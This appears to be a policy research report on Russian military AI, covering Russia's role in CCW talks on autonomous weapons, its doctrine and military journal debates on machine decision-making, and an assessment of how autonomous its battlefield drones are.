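# Russian Military AI and Russia's Place in Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence

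## What would make Russia a spoiler, a minor party or a necessary participant?

Russia uses artificial intelligence (AI) in its war against Ukraine and takes part in the main United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In November 2026 it kept those talks from becoming treaty negotiations by refusing to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Yet Russia trains no frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. So although it can halt an agreement on autonomous weapons, it would have very little to give up under one that limits frontier models.

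No international agreement in force limits the development of frontier AI. Governments that want one would have to decide how much to offer Russia for its signature, and that depends on which of three roles Russia would play. A spoiler is a state able and willing to stop, weaken or undermine an agreement that most others want. A minor party adds legitimacy or coverage when it joins, but its absence would not defeat the agreement's purpose. A necessary participant is a state without which the agreement cannot achieve its purpose.

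### What an agreement could limit

Talk of "AI weapons" tends to conflate three subjects. The narrowest is autonomous weapons, such as a drone that patrols a stretch of road after launch and dives on any vehicle its software classes as a tank, without a person choosing the vehicle. Military AI covers every military use of AI, including weapons, but much of it doesn't involve firing anything. For example, a program might search hours of reconnaissance video and mark possible artillery positions for an officer to check. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose models and the work of training them, such as a company's months-long training run in a large data centre.

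These categories partly overlap. An army that licensed a frontier model to draft its orders would be using both military AI and frontier AI, but not an autonomous weapon. The tank-hunting drone doesn't need a frontier model, because it can find its targets with recognition software small enough for a chip in the airframe.

An agreement on one subject can leave the others unregulated. A rule on autonomous weapons would govern how armed forces use them, and checking compliance would involve finding out who chose the target. A rule on frontier AI would govern training, and checks would focus mainly on compute, the computing power used to train a model, counted in operations or chips. A state could fully comply with either rule while ignoring the other. Even a strict ban on autonomous weapons would permit a program that recommends hundreds of targets a day to an officer who approves each in a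 few seconds.

### How much a person decides

Suppose an army sends a small attack drone with a camera, an explosive charge and recognition software against a column of trucks. The army can divide the work between a person and the software in several ways.

If a person must approve each attack, the drone's operator watches the video and picks a truck, and the drone attacks only when the operator gives the order. Specialists call this operator "in the loop". If a person only supervises, the software finds a truck and starts the attack by itself while the operator, now "on the loop", watches and can call it off. The value of that supervision depends on the radio link and on how many seconds the operator has. If no person is involved after launch, the operator sends the drone towards a square on the map and loses contact, and the software finds and strikes a truck.

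UN guidance cited in November 2026 by JURIST, a legal news service, defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The drone that flies on alone clearly fits this definition. The supervised drone is harder to place, since a person could intervene but need not. It counts as autonomous under the definition at the start of this section, because it will attack if the operator does nothing.

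Terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target, further complicates human control because an operator can approve an attack and then be unable to stop it. For example, an operator might pick a truck as the target before jamming cuts the link, and the software would then steer the drone the rest of the way.

People also shape an attack before launch. The army could restrict the drone to military trucks, to one square and to twenty minutes of flight. Russia puts considerable weight on such measures. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an essay on Russia's position, Moscow counts limits on target type, area and time as forms of human control, along with testing and operator training. It argues that a commander can keep oversight through mission planning and the authority to abort, without approving every engagement. Many other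 states want a common standard of "meaningful human control", which Russia rejects. Two governments can therefore both say that humans stay in control while referring to quite different drones.

Close human control also does not make an attack lawful. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. The Lieber Institute essay cites Russian crews who have hunted civilians with drones that they steer live through a fibre-optic cable until the moment of impact.

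### The convention and its consensus rule

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It has 128 parties. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists Russia, the United States, China and Ukraine, but not Iran or North Korea. The convention itself contains only general provisions, and five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting.

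CCW states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group consists of national delegations and is open to every party. It drafts texts and makes recommendations but cannot adopt law. Its 2023 mandate was to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS, the UN's term), without settling whether that instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the work to a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Delegations spent 30 formal days over three years on a draft that the chair kept revising, and adopted the result on 4 September. The parties, who hold a review conference every five years, then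 had to decide what to do with it.

The path to a new protocol is in Article 8 of the treaty, which the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005) reprints in full:

1. Any party may propose a protocol on a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover.
2. If a majority of the parties agree, and at least eighteen of them, the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference open to all states. A review conference may also take up the proposal.
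3. The conference may agree on a text, which it must adopt "in the same manner as this Convention".
4. The protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have notified their consent, and it binds only the states that consent.

A CCW protocol would also have a very different scope from a frontier AI agreement. The convention and its protocols apply in armed conflict, and a new protocol has to concern conventional weapons. They therefore do not cover a company that trains a model in peacetime, however capable the model is.

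Parties can use their veto at the third step, and in practice well before it, because they also settle mandates and reports by consensus. Consensus here means that no state formally objects. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that this is weaker than unanimity, because a state can join a consensus while disliking much of the text and putting its reservations on record. But a single formal objection blocks a decision, so each of the 128 parties has a veto. Monaco has as much blocking power as Russia, but the two differ in their readiness to use it and accept the diplomatic consequences.

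A delegation can also change a text just by threatening to object. At the September meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to the GGE's text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The report still went through by consensus.

The consensus rule has a thin legal basis. Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on disarmament diplomacy, pointed out that Article 8 does not contain the word "consensus". Nor does the rule on decisions in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), which only refers back to Article 8. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traced the practice to an accident in 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Later conferences treated this as the "manner" that they had to follow. In 1995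 the UN's legal office advised that a procedure nobody had decided on set no rule for the future and that the conference was free to choose another. Rosert proposed that the parties keep aiming for consensus but decide by a two-thirds majority when they cannot reach it.

There is a case for keeping the CCW's consensus rule. Rosert grants that states are more likely to obey rules they have agreed to, and Ebo and Prizeman credit consensus with keeping militarily significant states in the convention. The parties have not dropped the rule. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that any single country can still block an agreement.

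A protocol would bind only the states that accept it, so Russia could stay out and let the others adopt their text. Vetoing the text instead would most likely benefit Russia by preventing an agreed UN standard against which other governments could measure Russian weapons. This is an inference from how the treaty works, and no Russian official has put it that way.

### Tests for the three roles

Whether Russia can block the decision depends more on the forum than on Russia. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority suffices, and adopted it within weeks by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. States also agreed the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), after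 some of its members had opposed them there. Rosert counted 164 parties to the mine ban in 2021, compared with 125 to the CCW. In *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, In den Bosch told Le Poidevin (2026) that some countries might also pursue rules on autonomous weapons outside the CCW.

It also matters whether the decision would have passed without Russia's objection. Ebo and Prizeman note that when decisions require consensus, other states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects. In November 2026 JURIST attributed the failure to the United States as well as Russia, so there might have been no negotiating mandate even if Russia had not objected.

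**Can Russia defeat the agreement's purpose from outside?** This depends on whether members would still get what they wanted from the agreement, and stay in it, if Russia did not join and did as it liked. The mine ban is a warning that they might not stay. Russia never joined it and had no veto over it, yet European members have recently withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia. An outsider can also sell what the agreement bans to others, or host work that members have banned on their own territory.

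**Does Russia hold enough of what the agreement limits?** In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with one against and one abstaining. None of the nuclear-weapon states took part in the negotiations. France, a nuclear-weapon state, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the treaty would not lead to the dismantling of a single weapon. If the purpose was to reduce arsenals, the states that needed to take part were missing. Supporters can answer that they wanted to stigmatise the weapons and give states without them a stronger voice, and that the nuclear powers were not essential to either aim. Whether Russia holds enough to be necessary therefore depends on what the agreement is for.

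A spoiler is a state that can block a decision or defeat its purpose from outside, and is willing to. Willingness needs its own evidence, mostly from past conduct. A necessary participant is a state that holds so much of what the agreement limits that the others cannot reach the goal without it. If it is also hostile, it is a spoiler as well. A state that fails all three tests is a minor party. A state that holds little but could do damage from outside is harder to classify. The members may not need its signature, because they might contain the damage by other means, such as export controls or better security, but they still have to take it into account.

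Russia's role could differ from one agreement to the next. It can block a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons. If willing states instead adopted a treaty on these weapons by vote, Russia could not block it but could keep building and using the weapons. An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions would achieve little without Russia, given the size of its arsenal. A cap on the largest training runs would not currently constrain Russia, so the only question is what it could do from outside the agreement.

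### The evidence and its biases

Most of what outsiders know about Russian military AI comes from four kinds of source, each produced by people with a stake in the matter.

Russian official documents and military journals are the best guide to how the state and its officers want to use AI. The official documents declare policy, often for a foreign audience, and are poor evidence of practice. Journal authors write under censorship and frequently argue for systems they want the army to buy, so a detailed article on drone swarms may describe systems that do not exist.

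Hardware recovered from the battlefield is harder to fake. Examiners can identify the processor in a crashed drone and sometimes read its software. But a processor that can run image recognition does not prove that the drone chose its own target, and the wrecks intact enough to study are not a representative sample of what Russia launches.

Much of this material reaches the public through Ukrainian intelligence, which has better access than anyone else outside Russia. It has reason to stress the threat, because Ukraine wants weapons from its allies and sanctions on the foreign parts in Russian drones. It also has reason to withhold anything that would show Russia what Ukraine has learned. Its reports deserve more trust when they conflict with those interests, for example when they describe a Russian system as cruder than its reputation.

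UN records are reliable on what delegations said in open session and on the texts they adopted, but they omit much of the bargaining. Under the 2006 draft rules, working groups normally meet in private and only plenary meetings get summary records. For the closed sessions of November 2026, the fullest accounts come from people such as Løvold, who relied in part on what delegates said in the hallways and whose publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. Even records of open sessions need some care, because the United Nations produced its transcript of the September meeting by automatic speech recognition and warns that it is not an official record. In places, "LAWS" appears as "loss", and the chair's surname is spelled several ways.

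## What do Russian doctrine and military writing say about autonomy?

Russia has published no full doctrine on how its forces should use military AI and which decisions they should leave to people. Outsiders have to piece together its views from official documents and professional military journals. Most of the state's published strategies, decrees and concepts concern civilian AI, and its plans for which weapons to fund are secret. Officers and military scientists write more freely in the journals, including about machines that choose their own targets. Their articles show what the officer corps is thinking about, but they are not binding.

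### The official papers

The National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence sets the general direction. President Vladimir Putin approved it in October 2019, and the government updated it in February 2024. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, points out that the strategy names the United States and China as the leading countries and does not present Russia as their competitor in frontier research. The emphasis is on applying AI in industry, government and security, which in practice often means using models that others have built.

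The strategy promises little legislation on weapons. Colonel E. A. Glukhov, a military lawyer, complained in 2022 that the promised legislation was mainly civil, such as rules on who owns an AI product and who pays when one causes harm. His article is one of three that appear in English in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022). CNA is an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US Navy.

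Glukhov did find one provision of the strategy with consequences for autonomy. It defines AI as technology that imitates human cognitive functions, including learning by itself and finding solutions without a preset algorithm. He concluded that a military robot's program will in time differ from the one its makers installed, without anybody having changed it. This overstates the problem for most current weapons, since developers normally fix the parameters of a drone's recognition software before launch. But his conclusion explains why Russian lawyers worry so much about who is responsible for a machine's actions.

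Russia's closest thing to a doctrine is a Defence Ministry paper (the Concept) on how the armed forces are to develop and use weapons that contain AI. The ministry adopted it on 26 July 2022. Three weeks later, the ministry announced a new department for AI in weapons, according to C4ISRNET's *Russia military to develop weapons using artificial intelligence* (2022).

It is unclear how much of the Concept is public. Bendett wrote in *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024) that Russia made it public at the UN in March 2023. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a single Russian working paper, without a title, for that year's expert group, and this may be how the Concept reached the UN. In the views on military AI it sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2025, Russia gave the Concept's name and year in one sentence but did not quote from it. The Lieber Institute essay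 describes the Concept as internal guidelines on human accountability. Any text Russia released went to diplomats, and outsiders cannot compare it with the orders that units receive.

The State Armament Program, a classified ten-year plan that determines which weapons Russia develops and modernises, probably matters more than any of these papers. A military robotics programme that the Defence Ministry launched in 2014 is also classified. Outsiders know the priorities of both mostly from Putin's public remarks. In December 2022 he called for AI at all levels of military decision-making and said recent experience showed that the most effective weapons work quickly and almost automatically, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (2022).

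His instructions in 2025 were more specific. In April he told the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversees arms production, that automated command systems should use "protected" AI made in Russia. In June he ordered that the new State Armament Program be built around advanced technology, particularly AI, along with ground and naval robots. In November he said that defence and the security services must rely only on Russian AI, and he proposed a national headquarters to direct AI across the country. As Bondar reports them, none of these instructions limits what a machine may decide.

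The insistence on Russian software comes from the idea of "technological sovereignty". Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* defines this as less dependence on imported Western technology and more ability to make important systems at home. A nominally civilian draft strategy for unmanned aviation has the same aim and would replace foreign drones, parts and software with Russian ones. Its research priorities include autonomous navigation, computer vision and the control of swarms (groups of drones that coordinate their movements), all of which an army could use.

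In February 2026 Decree No. 116 created a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the director of the Federal Security Service (FSB). Military and security officials therefore have a seat on a body that sets civilian AI policy. It is less clear whether anyone outside the security establishment has a say over military AI. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said in February 2025 that Russia would pass no AI legislation for at least two years. A draft regulatory concept published that August included respect for human autonomy and a prohibition on harming people among its principles. A draft AI law followed in March 2026, sooner than Grigorenko had indicated, but it exempts defence. If parliament passed it in that form, the gap that Glukhov complained about in 2022 would remain.

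### The battlefield that officers want to change

The main forum for professional debate is *Military Thought* (*Voennaya Mysl*), the journal of the Russian General Staff. Its contributors base much of what they want from AI on their interpretation of the war in Ukraine.

Petersen, Schwartz and Rosa-Hernandez (2025) studied this literature for CNA after three years of the war. Russian authors readily admit that their ground forces could not carry out the operation they had trained for, in which tanks and motorised infantry break through a front and push deep behind it. They blame the "transparent battlefield", where drones and other sensors now detect any large formation as it gathers, and artillery and precision weapons disable it before it can attack.

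Most of the Russian writers want to restore manoeuvre rather than conclude from this that the age of the armoured breakthrough is over. They propose a larger army and better means of blinding the enemy's sensors and suppressing its fire, and they look to AI and new uncrewed systems to help. Petersen and colleagues call this a mixture of confirmation bias and "technological fetishism", in which the writers assume their concepts were right all along and expect new machines to make them work. Few of them propose rethinking the concepts or systematically improving training.

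Russian military writers thus discuss AI largely as a way to repair an existing way of fighting, and this affects which kinds of autonomy they focus on. An officer who wants to move a tank division under constant observation needs to find and destroy the enemy's drones and guns faster than they can react, so machines appeal to him for their speed.

### The case for machine decisions

Russian authors sometimes call the result "intellectualised" warfare. Bendett describes it as warfare in which AI analyses data and advises commanders and operators, and as the expected next stage after today's "digital" warfare. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) found that Russians do not yet generally use the term for warfare as a whole, although they write about the same changes.

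The idea builds on a Soviet one. For decades the Russian military has worked on automated command systems, which take in reports, apply rules written by programmers, and help a headquarters plan. Such a system can calculate how many shells a target needs, but it does not learn and cannot respond to enemy actions its programmers did not foresee. V. Burenok, whom Puranen and Kukkola call the leading Russian theorist of military AI, distinguishes AI by its intuition, adaptability and capacity to learn. Several authors go further and claim that AI can make decisions in war on incomplete information as the situation changes.

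"Transforming the Content of War", by Lieutenant General A. V. Serzhantov and two co-authors (*Military Thought*, issue 6, 2022), makes this case briefly. They argue that weapons have become so effective, and events move so fast, that a commander's mistake does more harm than it used to and may leave no time to correct it. Armies therefore need intelligence that anticipates events, and less delay between receiving information and acting on it. Networks should join reconnaissance and strike weapons into single systems. They expect that AI will then supply decisions fast and accurate enough for the situation, and they call this "the reality of tomorrow".

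The argument is stronger on speed than on accuracy. There would be no more time to correct a computer's mistake than a general's, and the paper offers no test results to show that the computer would make fewer. In discussing how to defeat a technologically advanced enemy, the paper also says that more complex command systems have more vulnerable parts, but it does not apply this to the system it recommends for Russia.

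The article also does not openly advocate weapons that kill without a person's approval. Its claim is about "management decisions", which could mean anything from allocating artillery to choosing a target. The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous. Serzhantov and his colleagues use it repeatedly, but often for groups of soldiers that can fight far from their headquarters, so a search of Russian journals for the word would return many passages about infantry.

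Other authors reviewed by Puranen and Kukkola are more explicit about weapons. They expect robots to eventually fight on land, at sea, in the air and in space, with the most advanced choosing and attacking targets independently, alone or in swarms. They also expect robots to reduce casualties and replace human specialists and costly aircraft, ships and vehicles. Some predict that AI will make weapons five to fifteen times more effective. Glukhov, citing American experts, gives a figure of 2 to 2.5 times for units with such machines. These estimates differ so widely that they are better read as signs of enthusiasm than as measurements.

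### Swarms as a threat

Russian officers also write about defending against swarms. In an unusually frank article on defence against small drones, published in issue 7 of 2022, Lieutenant General G. V. Yeryomin and Colonel S. N. Chorny state that existing measures are ineffective. Russian radars were designed for larger and faster targets and do not reliably detect small drones flying low and slowly. Anti-aircraft shells seldom hit them, the fuses of guided missiles may fail to go off near them, and medium-range and long-range missiles cost too much to use on them. An air defence unit also cannot fire fast enough against a group or swarm.

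They propose a layered system of small radars, cameras, radio direction-finding, jamming and cheap missiles. Commanders would decide which defence to use, and when, based on the flight path of each approaching drone. The authors do not suggest handing this decision to a machine. But the problem they describe is a strong reason to do so, because a crew that must identify and assign dozens of small targets in a short time will soon fall behind. Russian authors who are otherwise cautious about machine decisions are also most willing to allow them in point defence.

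### The case against

Glukhov's article "On Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Application in the Military Sphere," published in issue 8 of 2022, contains the fullest warning in the CNA collection.

Glukhov distinguishes automated weapons, which carry out steps specified by a programmer, from AI weapons, which receive only a goal from the operator and work out the steps themselves. If an AI weapon kills the wrong people, responsibility is hard to assign, because the developer can say that the program has changed since delivery, and the operator can say that he could not control a system whose rules he did not know. Glukhov adds that the Russian constitution forbids punishing an act that was not an offence when it was committed, so nobody can be punished for breaking rules on the use of AI weapons if no such rules exist.

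He also said that neither international law nor Russian legislation at the time required a person to take part when a robot kills.

To fill the gap, he proposed that Russia:

- list the important decisions that only a person may make, and the types of weapon that may not have AI because only a person should pull the trigger;
- define when a machine must stop an attack, for example when it sees a white flag, raised hands or a wounded soldier;
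- protect an operator who rejects the machine's recommendation.

The last proposal addresses a danger that remains even with formal human approval. Glukhov wrote that a person who presses whatever button the AI recommends is in the position of Pavlov's dog, "but only with a weapon". An officer who expects to be punished for overruling the computer will seldom do it, even if the manual requires human control.

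Yet Glukhov does not ask for a ban. He would let a machine act without approval in some cases, such as to destroy a missile or drone approaching a command centre, but he leaves open whether it may also do so in an attack. He concedes that modern combat is so fast that any delay in a decision can mean defeat. He ends by saying that only a human can reflect and show mercy, but also that the state that wins the AI race may gain an undeniable military advantage. He objects to machines that operate outside the law, and he wants the law written so that Russia can use autonomous machines.

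Other warnings are more technical. Puranen and Kukkola cite Galkin and Stepanov, who wrote in *Military Thought* in 2021 about the safety of AI in military systems, and Durnev and colleagues, who called in 2023 for an assessment of its risks. Drawing on such work, Puranen and Kukkola report that Russian authors recognise ethical and legal dangers, expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop, and usually dismiss the idea of humanoid "terminators".

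### Where the analysts disagree

Western analysts largely agree that Russian officers take AI seriously and fear falling behind. They differ on how much it has changed Russian thinking.

In 2023 CSIS's *In the Shadow of Ukraine* reported that Russian analysts expected the character of war to evolve rapidly. Two years later Petersen and colleagues found that drones had transformed tactics, but Russian views of strategy and large operations had changed little since before 2022, and most military elites thought the war confirmed those views. Puranen and Kukkola are less sure that so little has changed, and cite a Russian author who in 2025 called the invasion a watershed that contradicts earlier theory. They think the invasion may yet change how all the major powers understand war.

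Part of the difference comes from what each team read. Petersen and colleagues examined writing on land, sea and air operations, where AI is one remedy among several. Puranen and Kukkola searched for writing about AI, and people who write about AI tend to think it is important. Even so, Puranen and Kukkola conclude, much as Petersen and colleagues do, that Russian ideas are fairly traditional, with AI as an important tool within an older picture of war.

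Puranen and Kukkola compared the assumptions that Russian and Chinese writers each share, using publications from January 2014 to October 2024. In China, the Communist Party and the army define the approved view of how warfare is changing, which holds that "intelligentised" warfare is the next stage. Chinese writers expect AI to reshape military units, and some foresee humans and machines commanding together as a "hybrid intelligence". Russian writers disagree with one another more and look less far ahead. They mostly give AI a supporting role in command and hardly discuss how it would change the army's organisation.

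Chinese authors see AI as a chance to leap ahead of the United States, while Russian authors more often see it as a threat to nuclear deterrence, to control of the national information space and to Russia's standing as a great power. Russian authors also hope that AI will offset Western strength at low cost, but two of the seven assumptions that Puranen and Kukkola identify in Russian writing are about strategic stability and sovereignty. Bendett, by contrast, judged in 2024 that Russian thinking was consistent with that of other major powers. Both views can be right, since armies facing the same technical problem may want similar machines for different political reasons.

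The sources disagree more sharply about Russia's current use of AI in Ukraine. Bendett found it difficult to tell whether Russia had used AI-enabled weapons there at all. In 2025, Puranen and Kukkola still called AI a mostly "emerging and imaginary element" of the war. In April 2026, Bondar concluded that Russia had likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Her evidence deserves more weight here because it includes Ukrainian examinations of captured hardware, while the other two works rely mainly on published texts.

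### Does Russian thought keep humans in the loop?

Analysts often report that Russian military thinking keeps a human "in the loop", approving each attack. According to Bendett, the view is that humans must remain firmly in the loop in the near term, but technology will replace them in the long term. People who repeat this view tend to leave out the long-term part. Whether Russia would keep humans in the loop as software improves depends on its reasons for doing so now.

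Glukhov's remarks on mercy and his proposal to keep AI out of certain weapons altogether suggest that it could be a matter of principle. But he was asking for rules that did not exist, and he allowed exceptions. No public Russian document contains the list of forbidden weapons that he wanted. A state that held to the principle could publish such a list without revealing anything about its technology.

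Keeping a person in the loop could also reflect a judgement that the machines are not ready yet, and this explanation fits far more of the evidence. Predictions of autonomous combat robots in 10 to 15 years imply a delay, and Glukhov cites press reports that Russia will move to fully autonomous groups of drones by 2035. Operators steered the Russian "smart machines" he lists, the Uran-9 and Nerekhta ground robots, from about 1.5 kilometres away. Putin asks for robots with a high degree of autonomy and praises weapons that work almost automatically. If a person stays in the loop because recognition software still confuses a tractor with a tank, the person's role should shrink as the software improves. It could shrink sooner if jamming makes the radio link useless, because a drone that cannot decide for itself would then miss. The V2U is consistent with this, since according to Bondar it lacks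 the parts an operator would need to control it.

In its 2025 submission to the UN, Russia affirmed that humans bear responsibility for decisions to use force. It placed responsibility for an AI weapon on the official who assigns the mission and orders its use. It also wrote that states may ensure control "by means other than direct control", and that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene. The submission does not specify that this higher system must include a person. It lists continuous monitoring by an operator as one of several measures that could reduce risk.

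Russia has therefore promised less than the phrase "human in the loop" implies. Its position allows an officer to send an autonomous drone into a sector and let it choose its own targets, as long as the officer answers for the result. The Lieber Institute essay fairly describes the Russian documents as a framework of human accountability. Such a framework determines who is to blame after an attack, but it does not require a human in the loop to decide whether the attack happens.

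On balance, Russian writing supports human approval mainly as a temporary arrangement, though a minority of authors would keep it for some weapons on moral or legal grounds. The best evidence against this interpretation would be a Russian decision to hold back an autonomous weapon that worked. No such decision is publicly known, but one could have been made in secret.

### What the writing can predict

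The journals are most useful for showing what the military wants. When generals, military scientists and the president all ask for faster decisions, AI in command systems and Russian-made software, funding is likely to follow. Zatsarinny's 2025 article *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security*, published outside the General Staff's journal, discusses the same concerns and pays particular attention to American policy.

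This attention to the United States also suggests how Russia might respond to limits on military AI. Puranen and Kukkola cite Russian writers who accept that an AI arms race is dangerous but still consider military AI essential, because falling behind would threaten the country's sovereignty. People with this view are unlikely to favour limits that preserve an American lead, though they might be more open to limits that also bind the United States. Puranen and Kukkola expect that a change in American views on AI would probably change Russian views too.

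The articles' forecasts have been poor. Serzhantov and his co-authors reported an expert consensus that large-scale war was unlikely before 2030, and they expected mass armies to lose their usefulness. The journal printed this in the first months of the largest European war since 1945. The articles also appear to have predicted autonomous weapons too late. If Bondar is right about the V2U, Russia was using a fully autonomous drone years before the dates they gave.

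One reason is that the people who write the articles do not build most of the drones. Bondar found that successful Russian designs often begin with civilian engineers and volunteers working in garages. They do not need a doctrine before they connect a camera to a cheap processor. The state funds and mass-produces a design once it has worked at the front. Puranen and Kukkola also warn that debates among military scientists do not fully match what the Defence Ministry plans for. Even before the invasion, the ministry was developing weapons for limited high-technology wars and nuclear deterrence while theorists wrote about winning through information.

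The army has also moved away from what the theorists want. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* (2025), the army has reorganised at every level for positional war, in which front lines barely move, and is now probably incapable of effective large-scale manoeuvre. A unit fighting this kind of war has more immediate use for a drone that keeps flying through jamming than for an AI system to direct a tank breakthrough.

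Speeches that call AI a priority also give little indication of how much Russia spends on it. By Glukhov's figures, the Defence Ministry planned to spend just over 152 million roubles (about two million dollars) on AI research in 2021, while the Pentagon's AI budget that year was 2.5 billion dollars. A separate Russian contract for a military AI system was worth another 388 million roubles, and classified spending may have been much larger.

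Russian doctrine and military writing are least informative about what a Russian unit may let a machine do on a given day, which is what most interests anyone negotiating over autonomous weapons. Those permissions depend on orders that Russia does not publish and on software that its engineers can change within weeks.

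## Which AI-enabled weapons has Russia used, and how autonomous are they?

Outsiders have to judge the autonomy of Russia's drones from wreckage, intercepted video and interviews. In most of Russia's AI-enabled strikes, a person still chooses the target and software helps the drone reach it. Russia has probably given more autonomy to the versions of its V2U attack drone that Ukraine has recovered since October 2025, and to a variant of the cheap Molniya drone that it tested over the city of Zaporizhzhia in 2026. Neither appears to let an operator intervene after launch.

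| System | What a person does | What the software does | Evidence that software chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronshtadt's Orion | Flies the drone and chooses targets | Helps the crew interpret sensor data | None |
| Lancet | Chooses the target | Refines the final approach | Disputed |
| Molniya, standard version | Chooses the target and locks on | Follows it to impact | None |
| Shahed with camera and AI module | Can watch the video and steer | May recognise targets | Possible, unproven |
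| V2U with modem (mid-2025) | Can take over through a mobile network | Navigates and recognises objects | Possible, unproven |
| V2U without modem (late 2025) | Plans the mission before launch | Navigates and picks a target | Strong but indirect |
| Molniya, 2026 test version | Chooses a site or area before launch | Picks an object there | Strong, but from Ukrainian examiners |

To call a drone autonomous, an examiner has to show that its software, not an operator, chose the target in flight. If the drone has no radio, an operator could not have chosen the target in flight, but the drone may have flown to coordinates that its crew entered before launch.

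### Drones that still need an operator

Kronshtadt, a private maker of large long-range drones, promised swarms as early as 2021. Its planned Grom combat aircraft was to direct up to ten small drones, called Molniya, that would divide tasks among themselves in flight and choose a new leader if they lost theirs. The mass-produced Molniya is a different drone, which volunteers developed in their garages. In 2023 Kronshtadt turned to another manufacturer for swarm software, which Bondar takes as a sign that its own work had failed. In 2024 the Grom was still in development.

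Bondar found no verifiable evidence that Russia has used such a swarm, and the Ukrainian soldiers her team spoke to could not confirm one. Russia readily sends half-finished systems to the front, so the absence of swarms there is fairly good evidence that they don't work yet. Kronshtadt did deliver the Orion drone, which has a workstation that merges sensor data and shows the crew a three-dimensional picture of the terrain. Ukrainian specialists who took apart downed Orions found no sign of the advanced computers that onboard AI usually needs. By August 2025, industry observers expected Kronshtadt to go bankrupt.

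The Lancet, made by ZALA Aero, a company linked to the Kalashnikov arms group, is more successful. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area before diving on a target. Usually, a reconnaissance drone films a possible target, people at a ground station select it, and the station sends the target's position and picture to the Lancet. One operator told an interviewer that in the final approach he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA sells to civilian customers for inspecting energy infrastructure and spotting fires.

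Sources disagree about how much the Lancet does by itself in those last seconds. ZALA publicised a strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and reports of such hits suggested that software now controlled the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told Bondar's team that the manoeuvres looked like those of a human pilot. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* makes the much stronger claim that an Nvidia module lets the drone seek and track specific objects autonomously, alone or in groups. Tracking is consistent with the operator's account, but seeking would make the Lancet a different kind of weapon, one that finds its own targets. Even if the module makes that possible, its presence is weak evidence that crews use the drone that way.

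The standard Molniya has less advanced software and matters more for how many Russia launches. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. Early Molniyas cost around $300 each, while estimates for a Lancet go up to about $50,000.

The Molniya's operator finds a target on the video feed and locks on to it. The software then follows a moving, high-contrast patch in the image and corrects the drone's course, even if jamming cuts the link. It does not classify what it is following, so it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. Kohanets reported in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, had identified this function in intercepted footage by October 2025. According to Bondar, every mass-produced Molniya now has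 it.

This is terminal guidance, but descriptions of it can easily make a drone sound more autonomous than it is. Sokolov, in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, cites a defence-industry source who told the state news agency TASS in August 2025 that all new drone models in the combat zone could "guide themselves to the target without operator participation". For most models, this probably refers to the flight after lock-on. The Institute for the Study of War's earlier assessment, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target, and generally needed some communication as well. That is still a fair description of the Lancet and the standard Molniya.

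### Shaheds with cameras, and newer long-range weapons

Russia's main long-range drone is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia also builds under the name Geran. The ordinary version flies to fixed coordinates. In June 2025 Ukraine recovered a Shahed with a camera, a video link and an Nvidia Jetson computer, a small module sold for civilian robots.

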